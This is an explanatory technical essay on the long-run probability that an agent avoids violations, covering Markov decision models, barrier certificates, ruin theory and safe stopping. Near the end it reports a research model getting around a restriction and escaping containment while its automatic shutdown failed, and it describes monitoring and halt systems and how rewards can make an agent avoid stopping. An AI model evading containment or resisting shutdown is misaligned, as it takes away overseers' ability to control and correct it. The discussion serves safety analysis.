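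The first part follows from Lévy's lemma. Suppose the agent takes an action in some state infinitely often, and each time has a 1% chance of moving to state t. Those chances add up to infinity, so the agent almost surely visits t infinitely often too. An action that recurs forever therefore cannot lead outside the recurring states. After some point the run contains only recurring states and actions, and it keeps returning to each of these states, so it includes a path from any of them to any other. For the converse, if the agent picks at random among the permitted actions, the end component becomes a finite, strongly connected chain with no exits.

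In a finite model, violation is almost sure under every policy exactly when the agent cannot reach a violation-free end component without a violation on the way. This holds even for policies that use memory, planning or randomness. If the agent can reach such a component, some policy has a positive chance of getting there without a violation and can then stay there. If it cannot, runs that never violate have probability zero, because they would have to settle in such a component.

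### The algorithm

Finding out whether lasting safety is possible, and how probable it can be, takes five steps.

1. Delete every violating state.
2. Delete every action that has any chance of leading to a deleted state.
3. Delete every state that has no action left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing more disappears.
5. Compute the greatest probability, over all policies, of reaching a surviving state from the start.

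In every surviving state, the agent has an action that always leads to a surviving state, so it can avoid violations forever. The deletions never remove any part of a violation-free end component, because its permitted actions lead only to its own states. Every run that avoids violations forever therefore reaches the surviving states, and the probability from step 5 is the highest possible chance of never committing a violation. If no state survives, or the agent cannot reach one that does, that chance is zero.

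The first four steps use only the arrows, and each round of deletions removes at least one state or action, so they finish quickly. Step 5 needs the probabilities. It assigns a value of one to surviving states and zero to violating ones. Every other state takes the value of its highest-valued action. An action's value is the average value of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The correct values are the smallest solution to these equations. There can be other solutions because, when an agent can circle among a few states, the equations can also hold with all of those states sharing the same inflated value.

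Linear programming solves the problem exactly in polynomial time, but Brázdil and colleagues report that it often performs worse than other methods on systems with more than a few thousand states. The usual alternative starts with low values and raises them round by round, but it too cannot handle systems with more than a few million states. Until about a decade before their paper, popular tools could stop this process while the values were still much too low. Here, that error would understate how safe the agent can be. It would not affect the finding that failure is certain, which depends only on the graph.

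An optimal policy for step 5 needs neither memory nor randomness. It can always take the same action in the same state.

### A five-state example

Suppose an agent maintains a company's database. It can edit the live database, with a small risk of permanently destroying data, or it can transfer its work to an isolated copy. The copy is safe to edit, but the transfer is risky.

| State | Action | What may follow |
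|---|---|---|
| Live | continue | live 99.9%, violated 0.1% |
| Live | transfer | copy 95%, violated 5% |
| Copy | work | copy 80%, review 20% |
| Review | return | copy 100% |
| Review | release | staging 100% |
| Staging | deploy | live 100% |
| Violated | none | violated 100% |

The algorithm first deletes the violated state. Both actions in the live state may lead there, so it deletes both actions and the live state too. The staging state's only action leads to the live state, so the algorithm deletes staging in the next round. It then removes the release action from the review state but leaves the return action. The copy and review states remain, and with the work and return actions they form a violation-free end component.

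An agent that starts in the live state has a 95% chance of reaching the copy if it transfers at once. Continuing first only adds risk, so 95% is the best chance of lasting safety. An agent that releases its work after every review and then transfers again takes the 5% risk each time and almost surely commits a violation.

Over ten steps, however, the safest policy is to continue in the live state.

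| Number of steps | Survival, always continue | Survival, transfer at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 95% |
| 51 | 95.03% | 95% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 95% |
| Endless | 0% | 95% |

Laurenti and Lahijanian describe how to find the safest policy for a finite horizon by working backwards from the last step. At the horizon, the probability of a violation is 1 in violating states and 0 in all others. The calculation then moves back one step at a time to the start, choosing the action that gives the lowest expected value of this probability at the next step. In this example, the agent should continue if 51 or fewer steps remain and transfer if 52 or more do.

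This is a problem for agents that plan a short way ahead and then plan again. Suppose the agent computes the safest policy for the next ten steps, takes one step and repeats the calculation. It always has ten steps left, so it always continues. Each plan is optimal and has a 99% chance of success, but the agent's half-life is 693 steps and it almost surely destroys data eventually.

Discounting, which is common in machine learning, gives later outcomes less weight and can produce the same mistake. With a discount factor of 0.95, a violation counts 5% less for each step the agent delays it. The discounted risk is 1.9% for continuing forever and 4.75% for transferring, so the agent continues. In this example, it transfers only if the discount factor is above about 0.981. In *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki therefore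 discount the agent's rewards but not its probability of failure.

### A leak of one in a trillion

The verdict on the copy depends on the model's assumption that the agent has exactly zero chance of destroying live data while it works there. Suppose instead that every action in every state has an extra 10⁻¹² chance of leading to a violation. Every action in the copy and review states then has an arrow to the violated state, so the algorithm deletes everything. The best possible chance of lasting safety falls from 95% to zero.

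An agent that transfers immediately now has a 94.9999% chance of surviving a million steps, almost the same as before. Once it is working on the copy, its hazard is the one in a trillion per step considered earlier, which gives a half-life of about 693 billion steps.

Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, gives the smallest example of this jump. One state leads only to itself, so the probability of reaching another state is zero. If it leaks to the other state with probability ε per step, the probability of eventually reaching it is one, no matter how small ε is. Errors in the nonzero probabilities are much less serious. If two models have the same possible transitions, the difference between their best survival probabilities is at most

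(1 + d/η)^(2n) − 1,

where d is the largest difference between corresponding transition probabilities, η is the smallest nonzero probability in one of the models, and n is the number of states. In the five-state example without the leak, errors of up to one in a million in the nonzero probabilities can change the result by at most one percentage point.

Chatterjee argues that modellers often know which transitions are possible and have to estimate only their probabilities. Christ and Yannakakis (2022), in *The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes*, take the same view. They study how an algorithm performs when small random errors affect a model's numbers, but they keep the zeros at zero. If every zero became slightly positive, every policy would reach the target with probability one, and in their words "the problem has disappeared". The leak has the same effect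 in the database example. Every policy now fails eventually, so the endless horizon no longer gives a reason to prefer the copy, even though the copy is clearly the better place to work for any run longer than a minute.

Whether to trust a zero probability depends on the reason for it. A language model usually gives every possible next word some probability, so a finite model in which the agent never writes a delete command is hard to justify. If the agent's account lacks permission to delete anything, it is easier to justify assuming that the command has no effect. But because of software bugs, hardware faults and administrators' mistakes, the chance that the command deletes something is probably still not exactly zero.

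A zero that comes from counting is weaker still. Dhodapkar and Pishori's chain is built from fewer than 9,000 recorded moves, so a transition with a probability of one in a million would almost certainly be missing from it. However long a run stays inside a set of states, it could have missed an exit with a low enough probability. In *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015) show that an observer can infer that there is no exit if they know a lower limit on every nonzero transition probability in the system. If that limit is 1%, a run that visits every state in the set 500 times without leaving has less than a 1% chance of having missed an exit. For the same confidence, a limit of 10⁻¹² would require about 4.6 trillion visits to each state, or about 146,000 years of visiting each state once per second.

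According to Daca and colleagues, knowing such a limit is a light assumption in many realistic cases, for example when a written program specifies the probabilities. No one has written down the transition probabilities of a language-model agent, so the assumption is not light there. Daca and colleagues also point out that claims about a fixed number of steps, such as the chance of a violation within 1,000 steps, don't require it.

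A modeller can avoid the problem by giving up the claim of permanent safety. Over a finite run, the omitted leaks raise the risk by at most the sum of their probabilities, which for the agent on the copy is about 0.003% in a year. The modeller can then conclude that the copy is safe apart from the risks the model omits, and the operator still has to estimate the size of those risks.

The graph without the leaks is still useful for periods too short for the leaks to matter. *Stable states of perturbed Markov chains* (2015) formalises this with an *essential graph*, which leaves out every transition whose probability becomes negligible compared with the largest ones as ε shrinks towards zero. In the database example, the essential graph has no transition from the copy state to the violated state, and the agent can again stay in the copy and review states. The full graph describes what happens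 after hundreds of billions of steps.

A verdict of certain failure is less fragile than a verdict of permanent safety. If every policy almost surely leads to a violation, then there is a finite number of steps within which every policy leads to one with at least 99% probability. Small enough changes to the model barely affect what happens in a fixed number of steps, so they cannot turn certain failure into likely survival. How small is small enough depends on the hazard. Suppose the model omits a way into a truly safe state that has a probability of 10⁻¹² per step. If the hazard is 0.1% per step, almost no runs would reach that state before a violation, but if the hazard is also 10⁻¹², about half would. Permanent shutdown may be such a state, if the agent can carry it out.

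### When the agent cannot see its state

So far the agent has always known which state it is in. Suppose instead that the transfer to the copy sometimes fails silently, and the copy looks exactly like the live database. The agent then has to choose the same action whether or not the transfer worked. The standard model for this is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which several states may produce the same observation.

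Applying the algorithm to the sets of states the agent could be in can give the wrong answer, as *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) shows with a four-state example. In terms of the database, the agent starts a transfer and ends up in the copy, where it is safe forever, or, if the transfer fails, in the live database. After every clean step, both are still possible. A violation can always follow from this pair of possibilities, so the graph of sets has the violated state as its only bottom component, which wrongly suggests that a violation is certain.

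Suppose the transfer succeeds half the time, and the hazard is 0.1% per step when it fails. The agent has a 50% chance of never committing a violation. Each clean step is evidence that it is in the copy, and after 5,000 of them the chance that it is still in the live database falls to 0.7%. Given the agent's observations, the hazard never reaches zero, but it falls fast enough that its sum over all steps is finite. The set of possible states does not reflect this change because it stays the same throughout.

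Chatterjee and colleagues also give a correct test. If the agent has any chance of staying safe forever, it can safely reach some state from which a policy based only on observations avoids violations with certainty. The agent doesn't need to know that it has reached this state. Checking whether such a state exists takes exponential time in the worst case, compared with polynomial time when the agent sees everything. The policy may also need exponential memory.

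Memory matters because past observations carry information about the present state. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (2020) gives a small model in which a policy that sees the full state reaches a target with certainty. A policy that sees only the current observation succeeds at most 37 times in 64, or about 58% of the time. A policy that also remembers earlier observations can succeed 65% of the time, but not 70%.

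Computing exact probabilities is harder still, because no algorithm can decide, for every partially observable model, whether the best probability of reaching a given set of states exceeds a given threshold. The software described in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) therefore approximates that probability. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains informally that the model has finitely many states, but the agent's uncertainty is a probability distribution over them, and there are infinitely many such distributions. An algorithm may have to search through infinitely many plans to tell whether a good enough one exists.

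The best probability of staying safe forever is also undecidable in this exact sense, but *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020) argues that an algorithm can approximate it. Finite horizons already give upper bounds, since an agent cannot be more likely to stay safe forever than for n steps.

Reaching a goal is harder to analyze than avoiding a violation. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) recount in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* that no algorithm can, in general, distinguish models where the best probability of reaching the goal is above two thirds from those where it is below one third. They connect such impossibility results with the agent's inability to identify the end component in which it will stay. Their algorithm approximates the probability for models in which an agent never loses track of its state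 once it knows it. They include models of an agent placed in one of several known environments without being told which. If an action's outcomes have different odds in two of these environments, the agent can repeat the action until it can tell the two apart with near certainty.

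## Infinite state spaces: sets that are never left and margins that grow

The argument for finite models uses the smallest nonzero transition probability, and a model with infinitely many states may not have one. For example, a car's speed can take any value in a range, and an agent that keeps adding files to an unlimited disk has no largest state. In such a model, a run may stay safe forever even though a violation is possible from every state. This cannot happen if the safe states form a compact set and the system moves continuously.

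### Compact safe sets

A set of points in ordinary space is *compact* if it is bounded and contains its boundary, like the interval from −1 to 1 with both endpoints included. The dynamics are *weakly continuous* if a small change in the present state changes the distribution of the next state only slightly. When the safe set is compact and the dynamics are weakly continuous, the system has a positive probability of staying safe forever from some state exactly when the safe set contains a non-empty subset that the system leaves with probability zero. Such a subset plays the role of a violation-free end component in a finite model. *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes* (Tkachev and Abate, 2012) proves this theorem.

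Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, give a short proof. Let V(x) be the probability of staying safe forever from state x. Under the two conditions, V reaches its maximum at some safe state. Suppose this maximum is positive and the system is in a state that attains it. V there equals the average of V over the possible next states, with unsafe states counting as zero. No next state exceeds the maximum, so almost every next state must attain it too. The system therefore stays among these states with probability 1, and since they are all safe, the maximum is 1.

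From the best starting state, the chance of staying safe forever is therefore either zero or one. Tkachev and Abate show that if it is zero, there is a fixed number of steps, m, such that the system has at least some fixed positive chance of leaving the safe set within m steps, whichever safe state it starts from. The chance of survival then shrinks by at least a constant factor every m steps, as in the finite case.

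The deletion algorithm for finite models can also find a subset that the system never leaves, but it may never finish when there are infinitely many states. If some round deletes every state, the system is certain to exit.

For an agent that chooses its actions, each state in the subset needs only one action that keeps the system inside. *Quantitative Model-Checking of Controlled Discrete-Time Markov Processes* (Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues, 2014) shows that in a continuous model every compact safe set has a largest subset of this kind, though it may be empty.

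### Bounded noise and Gaussian noise

Suppose the state is a number x, and a violation occurs if it leaves the interval from −1 to 1. At every step, the system halves x and adds random noise:

x′ = x/2 + noise.

If the noise always lies between −0.5 and 0.5, then x′ is at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and at least −1. The system therefore never leaves the interval, whatever the probabilities of the noise values.

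If the noise can be as large as 0.6 in either direction, the first round of deletions removes all states more than 0.8 from zero. From 0.9, for example, the next state could be 0.45 + 0.6 = 1.05. The second round removes all states more than 0.4 from zero, and the third removes the rest, so exit is certain. From any state, three shocks in a row are enough to push the system out if each is larger than 0.58 and points away from zero. If the noise is uniform, the probability of three such shocks is one in 216,000, so the system takes at most 648,000 steps on average to exit.

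Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, has no upper limit, so the system has some chance of leaving the interval at the next step from every state, and the first round deletes them all. Tkachev and Abate note that the same holds for any compact set of numbers if the system adds Gaussian noise of fixed size at every step.

The wait can still be extremely long. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the distribution of x settles into a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1/√(1 − 1/4), or about 0.1155. The ends of the interval are 8.66 of these standard deviations from zero. The chance that x is outside the interval is about 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the mean wait is about 2 × 10¹⁷ steps. Most exits would go roughly from near zero to 0.25, then 0.5, then 1, and the last move needs a shock of 7.5 times the noise's standard deviation.

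| Standard deviation of the noise | Mean number of steps until exit | Time at one step per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 7 billion years |
| 0.15 | 130 million | 4 years |
| 0.2 | 67,000 | 19 hours |

Small errors in estimating the size of the noise therefore matter far more to an operator than the certainty of exit in every row.

The system in the first row becomes safe forever if the bell curve is cut off at five standard deviations, because the noise then stays between −0.5 and 0.5. The cut removes only shocks that occur about once in 1.7 million steps, nearly all of which would have done no harm. Tkachev and Abate prove that permanent safety is always this fragile, because a leak like the one in the database example reduces its probability to zero in continuous models too. They conclude that a negligible change to a model fitted only to measurements can always eliminate the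 never-left subset. A bound on the noise therefore needs a physical or logical reason, such as a motor's maximum force.

Unbounded noise also makes risk build up under controllers that check only the immediate future. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2021) write in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* that such a controller may keep the system moving into the safe region on average but leave rare large deviations uncontrolled.

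### Finding an invariant set and reaching it

An *invariant set* is one that the system never leaves once inside, whatever disturbances occur. This is slightly stronger than leaving with probability zero, because it also covers disturbances that have probability zero. Wu and colleagues give conditions under which this difference disappears. The safe set must be compact, the next state must depend continuously on the current state and a disturbance, and the disturbances at different steps must be independent and follow the same distribution. The distribution may be unknown, but the possible disturbances must form a known compact set, and every neighbourhood of every disturbance in it must have positive probability. Under these conditions, there is a starting state from which the system has a positive probability of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a non-empty compact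 invariant set.

The reason is that if one disturbance could push the system out of the never-left subset, then by continuity all sufficiently similar disturbances would too. Together, these disturbances would have positive probability, but the system leaves the subset with probability zero, so no such disturbance exists. Whether permanent safety is possible therefore depends only on the range of the disturbances. In the interval example, noise that is almost always tiny but can reach 0.6 makes exit certain, just as uniform noise does.

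Given this result, a designer can certify permanent safety in two steps. The first is to find an invariant set inside the safe set, which requires knowing only the dynamics and the range of disturbances. The second is to show that the system will probably reach this set without a violation on the way. Once the system enters the set, it accumulates no further risk.

For the second task, Wu and colleagues use a function that is positive on the starting states and cannot exceed a fixed maximum until the system reaches the invariant set. At each step before then, the function grows by a fixed factor with probability at least 1 − ε. After K such increases in a row it would exceed the maximum, so the system must have reached the invariant set by then. The chance of staying safe forever is therefore at least (1 − ε)^K, where K counts only the steps needed to reach that set. The designer estimates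 the one-step probability from sampled disturbances, so the bound holds with a stated confidence, which is 99.9% in the paper's experiments. Such a guarantee is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC).

In one example from Wu and colleagues, the safe set is a disc of radius 1. At distance r from the centre, the worst possible disturbance multiplies the distance by 0.9 + r². If r² is at most 0.1, no disturbance can increase the distance, so the inner disc with a tenth of the total area is invariant. It is also the largest invariant set, so a method that must allow for every disturbance cannot certify any starting point outside it. But disturbances close to the worst case are very rare. With ε = 3%, Wu and colleagues certify a region covering 43% of the safe disc with at least an 80% chance of permanent safety. A starting point 0.45 from the centre gets a bound of 0.97², or 94%. Under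 an earlier method that multiplies by 0.97 at every step, the guaranteed chance of safety falls below 5% after 100 steps.

The designer must still justify the assumed range of disturbances, and samples are poor evidence for it. In this example, the sample-size formula requires about 1,500 disturbances. If they were drawn from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, there would be a 99.9% chance that all of them lay between −0.5 and 0.5, so the data would almost certainly look consistent with an invariant interval even though none exists.

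### Barrier certificates

Exact probabilities are hard to compute in continuous models. In a two-dimensional example, Tkachev and Abate needed 24 hours of computing to find the chance of permanent safety to within 0.23. A *barrier certificate* provides an upper bound on the risk with less work. It is a function B that gives every state a non-negative number, with three properties:

- B is at most η in every starting state.
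- B is at least β in every unsafe state, where β is greater than η.
- From any safe state, the expected value of B at the next step is at most c higher than its present value.

To obtain the bound, freeze B at its current value as soon as a violation occurs. Its expected value after T steps is then at most η + cT. Every run with a violation contributes at least β to that average, so the probability of a violation within T steps is at most

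(η + cT)/β.

*Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2021) gives this bound for systems whose controller may choose its actions, and describes how software can search for suitable polynomials. For polynomials of a fixed degree, the computation needed grows polynomially with the number of state variables, whereas for dividing the state space into a grid it grows exponentially.

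How tight the bound is depends heavily on the choice of B. For the interval with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, a simple choice is B(x) = x². Its expected value at the next step is x²/4 + 0.01, so c = 0.01. If the system starts at zero, the bound is T/100, which reaches 100% after 100 steps. A much better choice is B(x) = e^(35x²), which equals 1 at zero and about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ at the ends of the interval. Its expected value rises by at most 2.5 per step. Over a year at one step per second, the resulting bound on the risk is about one in 20 million. The actual risk is closer to one in 7 billion.

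Even this bound reaches 100% after about 20 million years. Any bound with a positive c eventually becomes useless, so a guarantee for an endless run needs c = 0. The bound is then η/β for every T, and so for the whole run. This is *Ville's inequality*: if a non-negative quantity starts at η and its expected value never rises, the chance that it ever reaches β is at most η/β. For example, a gambler who starts with one dollar, plays only fair games and cannot borrow has at most a 1% chance of ever holding 100 dollars.

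A function with c = 0 may not exist. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bounded safe set with Gaussian noise added at every step. The system is certain to leave this set eventually, so no certificate can show that the probability of leaving is below one. For other systems, failing to find a certificate may only mean that the search was too narrow. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) proves that, under suitable assumptions, a certificate exists whenever a system reaches its target safely with the required probability from every state in a compact starting set.

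Gaussian noise does not always make exit certain. Tkachev and Abate study systems in which the noise is proportional to the state. In the simplest case, x′ is x multiplied by a Gaussian random number with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The expected value of x′² is then x², so B(x) = x² is a certificate with c = 0. From x = 0.1, the chance of ever leaving the interval from −1 to 1 is at most 1%. The state usually shrinks towards zero, where there is no noise to move it.

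This example also shows why the theorem's conditions are necessary. If zero counts as unsafe, the safe set is no longer compact, because its points approach zero but zero is not in it. It also no longer contains any subset that the system never leaves. A system that starts at 0.1 still has at least a 99% chance of staying safe forever, because it approaches zero without reaching it. Tkachev and Abate get the same result by keeping zero in the safe set but making the system jump from zero to 2. The safe set is then compact, but the dynamics are not continuous.

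### A reserve that drifts upward

An unbounded safe set can also allow lasting safety without an invariant set. Suppose a reserve starts at 20 units, and at each step it rises by one with probability 0.55 or falls by one with probability 0.45. If it reaches zero, it is permanently ruined. The reserve might be the number of intact backups of a database, in which case ruin is the loss of the last backup.

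Ruin is possible from every state, since a long enough losing streak can exhaust any reserve. No set of safe states is therefore invariant. But the function B(x) = (9/11)^x is a barrier certificate. From a reserve of x, its expected value at the next step is

0.55 × (9/11)^(x+1) + 0.45 × (9/11)^(x−1) = (9/11)^x × (0.45 + 0.55),

which equals its present value. B is 1 at ruin and (9/11)^20 at the start, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever being ruined is at most (9/11)^20, or about 1.8%. This is also the exact probability. If the reserve is never exhausted, it almost surely grows without limit and B falls to zero, so the ruined runs must account for all of B's expected value.

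The proof for compact sets fails here because the chance of lasting survival, 1 − (9/11)^x, has no maximum, since it approaches 1 as the reserve x grows but never reaches it. The hazard is never permanently zero, but it falls fast enough as the reserve grows that its sum over all steps is finite. After 1,000 steps, a surviving reserve is typically around 120, and from there the chance of eventual ruin is about 3 in 100 billion.

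The chance of ruin depends on the upward drift. If the margin starts at 20 units and has a 0.51 probability of rising at each step, the chance of eventual ruin is 45%. At 0.50, the chance is 100% even though the hazard falls towards zero, because the hazard at step k is about 1/(2k) and the sum of these hazards is infinite. The chance of surviving a million steps is then about 1.6%. At 0.49, ruin comes after 1,000 steps on average.

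In 1903, the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg modeled this problem for an insurer that collects premiums at a constant rate and pays claims of random size at random times. Harald Cramér developed the model further in the 1930s. If premiums only match the average cost of claims, ruin is certain. If premiums are higher and very large claims are rare enough, the chance of ever being ruined from an initial reserve u is at most e^(−Ru), where R depends on the premiums and the distribution of claims. The function e^(−Ru) is again a barrier certificate with c = 0. For example, if premiums exceed average claims by 10% and claim sizes follow an exponential distribution, an insurer with a reserve of 50 times the average claim has about a 1% chance of ruin. When very large claims are more common, extra reserves can provide much less protection.

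Real reserves rarely grow without limit, because storage fills up, budgets are finite, and an insurer's owners may withdraw profits. If the reserve in the example is capped at 40 units, the model has finitely many states and ruin is certain, after about 165,000 steps on average. With a cap of 100 units, ruin is still certain but takes about 28 billion steps on average.

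## Stopping in a safe state

Most agents don't have to run forever. An agent that stops in a safe state and stays there takes no further risk, and its designer can decide how soon it stops.

### The race between a violation and a stop

Suppose each step brings a violation with probability ε or a safe stop with probability s, and otherwise leaves the agent running as before. Let P be the probability that the run ends in a violation. The first step contributes ε. With probability 1 − ε − s the run continues, and from there its chance of ending in a violation is again P. So

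P = ε + (1 − ε − s)P,

which gives

P = ε/(ε + s).

The run lasts 1/(ε + s) steps on average, so P is ε times the mean number of steps. If ε is one in a million and the run lasts 1,000 steps on average, the total chance of a violation is 0.1%. A fixed limit of 1,000 steps gives almost the same figure, but if the run never stops, a violation is certain to happen eventually.

| Chance of a safe stop per step | Mean length of the run | Total chance of a violation |
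|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 steps | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,901 steps | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90,909 steps | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 500,000 steps | 50% |
| zero | 1,000,000 steps | 100% |

The hazard can vary from step to step. If it never exceeds ε, the total risk is at most ε times the mean number of steps, under any stopping rule. If the hazard is sometimes high, the total risk still stays low as long as the chance of stopping rises with it. For example, if a stop is at least 99 times as likely as a violation at every step, at most 1% of runs end in a violation.

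In *Finite models*, the agent could choose actions that led it to safety. *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) extends that calculation to continuous states, such as those of aircraft that must reach their destination without colliding. It also shows that a discount factor is equivalent to a random stop. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise interprets the discount factor as the probability that an episode continues. The database agent with a discount factor of 0.95 calculated a risk of 1.9% for staying in the live database. That figure is correct if someone shuts the agent down with probability 5% before each step, but the true risk is 100% if nobody does.

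Rewards can also make an agent avoid stopping. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for a safe stop, loses 1 for a violation and gets nothing for the steps in between. The best policy then maximises the chance of stopping safely. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that adding 1 point to every reward makes the agent avoid the safe stop for as long as it can, because a stop now earns 2 points once and every further step earns 1. The same change would make no difference in a run of fixed length. Subtracting points for each step has the opposite effect. If the agent loses as many points per step as a safe stop earns, the best policy is to end the run quickly, even by a violation.

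### When stopping pays

Suppose every step brings a benefit b, a violation costs L and ends the run, and the hazard is always ε. Each step is then worth b − εL on average, and any plan is worth

(b − εL) × (mean number of steps).

The operator should never stop the agent if b, the benefit per step, is greater than εL, the expected loss per step, and should never start it if b is smaller. Stopping partway is never the best choice, however long the agent has run without a violation. With a hazard of one in a million and a benefit of $1 per step, the break-even loss is $1 million. If the loss is $500,000, the operator should, under this rule, run the agent until the violation happens, for an expected net gain of $500,000. That makes sense only if the operator can put a price on the loss L and has the right to risk it.

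If the hazard rises during a run, there is a best time to stop. Suppose the hazard at step k is k billionths, perhaps because the agent's context keeps growing. Suppose also that each step earns b = $1 and a violation loses L = $1 million. The expected loss from a step reaches $1 at step 1,000, so the operator should stop there. A run of that length has a 0.05% chance of a violation and an expected net gain of about $500. At 2,000 steps, the expected net gain would fall to about zero.

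This rule looks only one step ahead. *Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems* (2026) gives a theorem that the rule is optimal if, once stopping is at least as good as taking one more step, stopping remains at least as good at every later time. A falling hazard violates that condition. Suppose b is $1, L is $10,000, and the hazard is 1% at the first step and 0.001% at every later step. The first step loses $99 on average, but each later step gains about 90 cents, so the run is worth starting if it will last more than about 112 steps.

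Uncertainty about the hazard gives the operator a reason to stop only if they can observe a warning. Suppose 1% of agents are faulty, with a hazard of one in 10,000 per step, and the rest have a hazard of one in ten million. If a violation does 100,000 times as much harm as a step does good, a step is worth taking only when the estimated hazard is below one in 100,000. The estimate for a new agent is about one in 900,000, which is below that threshold. Steps without a violation only lower the estimate, so they never justify stopping.

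Suppose faulty agents have a harmless near miss about once in 1,000 steps, 100 times as often as sound ones. An early near miss raises the chance that the agent is faulty from 1% to about 50%, and the estimated hazard to one in 20,000. If the job has 1,000 steps left, the operator should stop the agent, because even 1,000 clean steps would lower the estimate only to about one in 40,000. If the job has a million steps left and no other agent can do it, the operator should let the agent continue, because a sound agent would gain more than 900,000 times b and a faulty one would lose at most 100,000 times b.

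### What counts as a safe stop

A parked car can stay parked, and a spacecraft can enter safe mode, in which it switches off whatever it doesn't need, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions. An aircraft in flight, however, has to land before it can stop, and it can still crash on the way down.

*Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (Sun, Hu and Ye, 2025) studies this problem for systems such as drones. The drone is normal, defective or failed, and the operator has to infer a defect from unreliable sensor readings. Aborting takes time, during which the drone may fail, so beyond a certain point in the mission it is never worthwhile. Before that point, in the simplest version of the model, the operator should abort only if the probability of a defect is within a certain range. The top of that range is below 100%, so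 even a confirmed defect does not always justify turning back, presumably because a defective drone may also fail on the way home, and turning back gives up the mission.

Other systems must hand their work to something else before they can stop. Sun and colleagues cite an estimate that heart-lung machines have an electrical failure in one of every 1,000 operations. The staff may then have to pump the patient's blood with a hand crank, which is less reliable. An AI agent that drafts a report can stop at almost any moment, but one that manages a hospital's drug orders needs a person or a simpler program ready to take over. The timing also matters, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave both copies incomplete.

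Driverless taxis show that a vehicle at rest isn't always safe. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and mobile networks, and Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stopped cars could be a hazard in an earthquake, flood or fire. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo says they passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent a remote worker a confirmation request first, and the outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed.

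The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith discusses the case in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. In the engineering standard for automated driving, a "minimal risk condition" is the state a car should reach when it cannot go on. Smith has argued for years that the standard should set a minimum for how safe that state must be. In Smith's view, a car that waits in a live lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs in a lower class of automation. Some of the stopped taxis also blocked one another, so a stop that is fairly safe for one car was worse when many cars stopped at once.

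If a stop itself causes a violation with probability q, the total risk becomes

(ε + sq)/(ε + s).

For the run of 1,000 steps with a one-in-a-million risk each, a q of 1% raises the total risk from 0.1% to 1.1%. Stopping is then ten times as risky as all the work before it, and the total risk cannot fall below 1% no matter how early the agent stops.

### When the stop mechanism fails

A stop mechanism that sometimes fails at random does little harm if the stop can be retried. If one attempt in ten fails in the same example, the run lasts about 11% longer and the total risk rises from 0.1% to 0.11%. A permanent fault is much worse. If the mechanism has a 1% chance of being permanently broken and nobody notices, 1% of runs continue until a violation occurs, which raises the total risk to 1.1%. Regular testing can turn a permanent fault into a temporary one.

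In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models got around a restriction during a run. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

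OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) sets out the company's safeguards from training to deployment. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks running research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models' output if Control Room itself goes down. Stopping by default suits research jobs, which can usually wait, but it would be a poor choice for an agent whose work other people depend on from minute to minute.

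A faster halt can greatly reduce the chance of a violation. Suppose an agent takes one step per second and its hazard has risen to 0.1% per step by the time someone decides to intervene. Its chance of a violation before it stops is 3.4% if the halt takes 35 seconds, and 99.99% if it takes two and a half hours. But these figures exclude any delay before the decision. If an alert again took 15 minutes and a person took another three to decide, a 35-second halt would account for only about 3% of the total delay, and the agent would have a 67% chance of a violation before it stopped. Faster detection would then help far more than a faster halt.

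### Pauses and fresh starts

A stop ends the risk only if nobody restarts the agent. Suppose the operator restarts it after 99 of every 100 stops and the hazard stays the same. The run of 1,000 steps becomes a series of up to 100 such runs on average, and the total risk rises from 0.1% to 9.1%. If the operator always restarts it, a violation is certain again, and the pauses only delay it.

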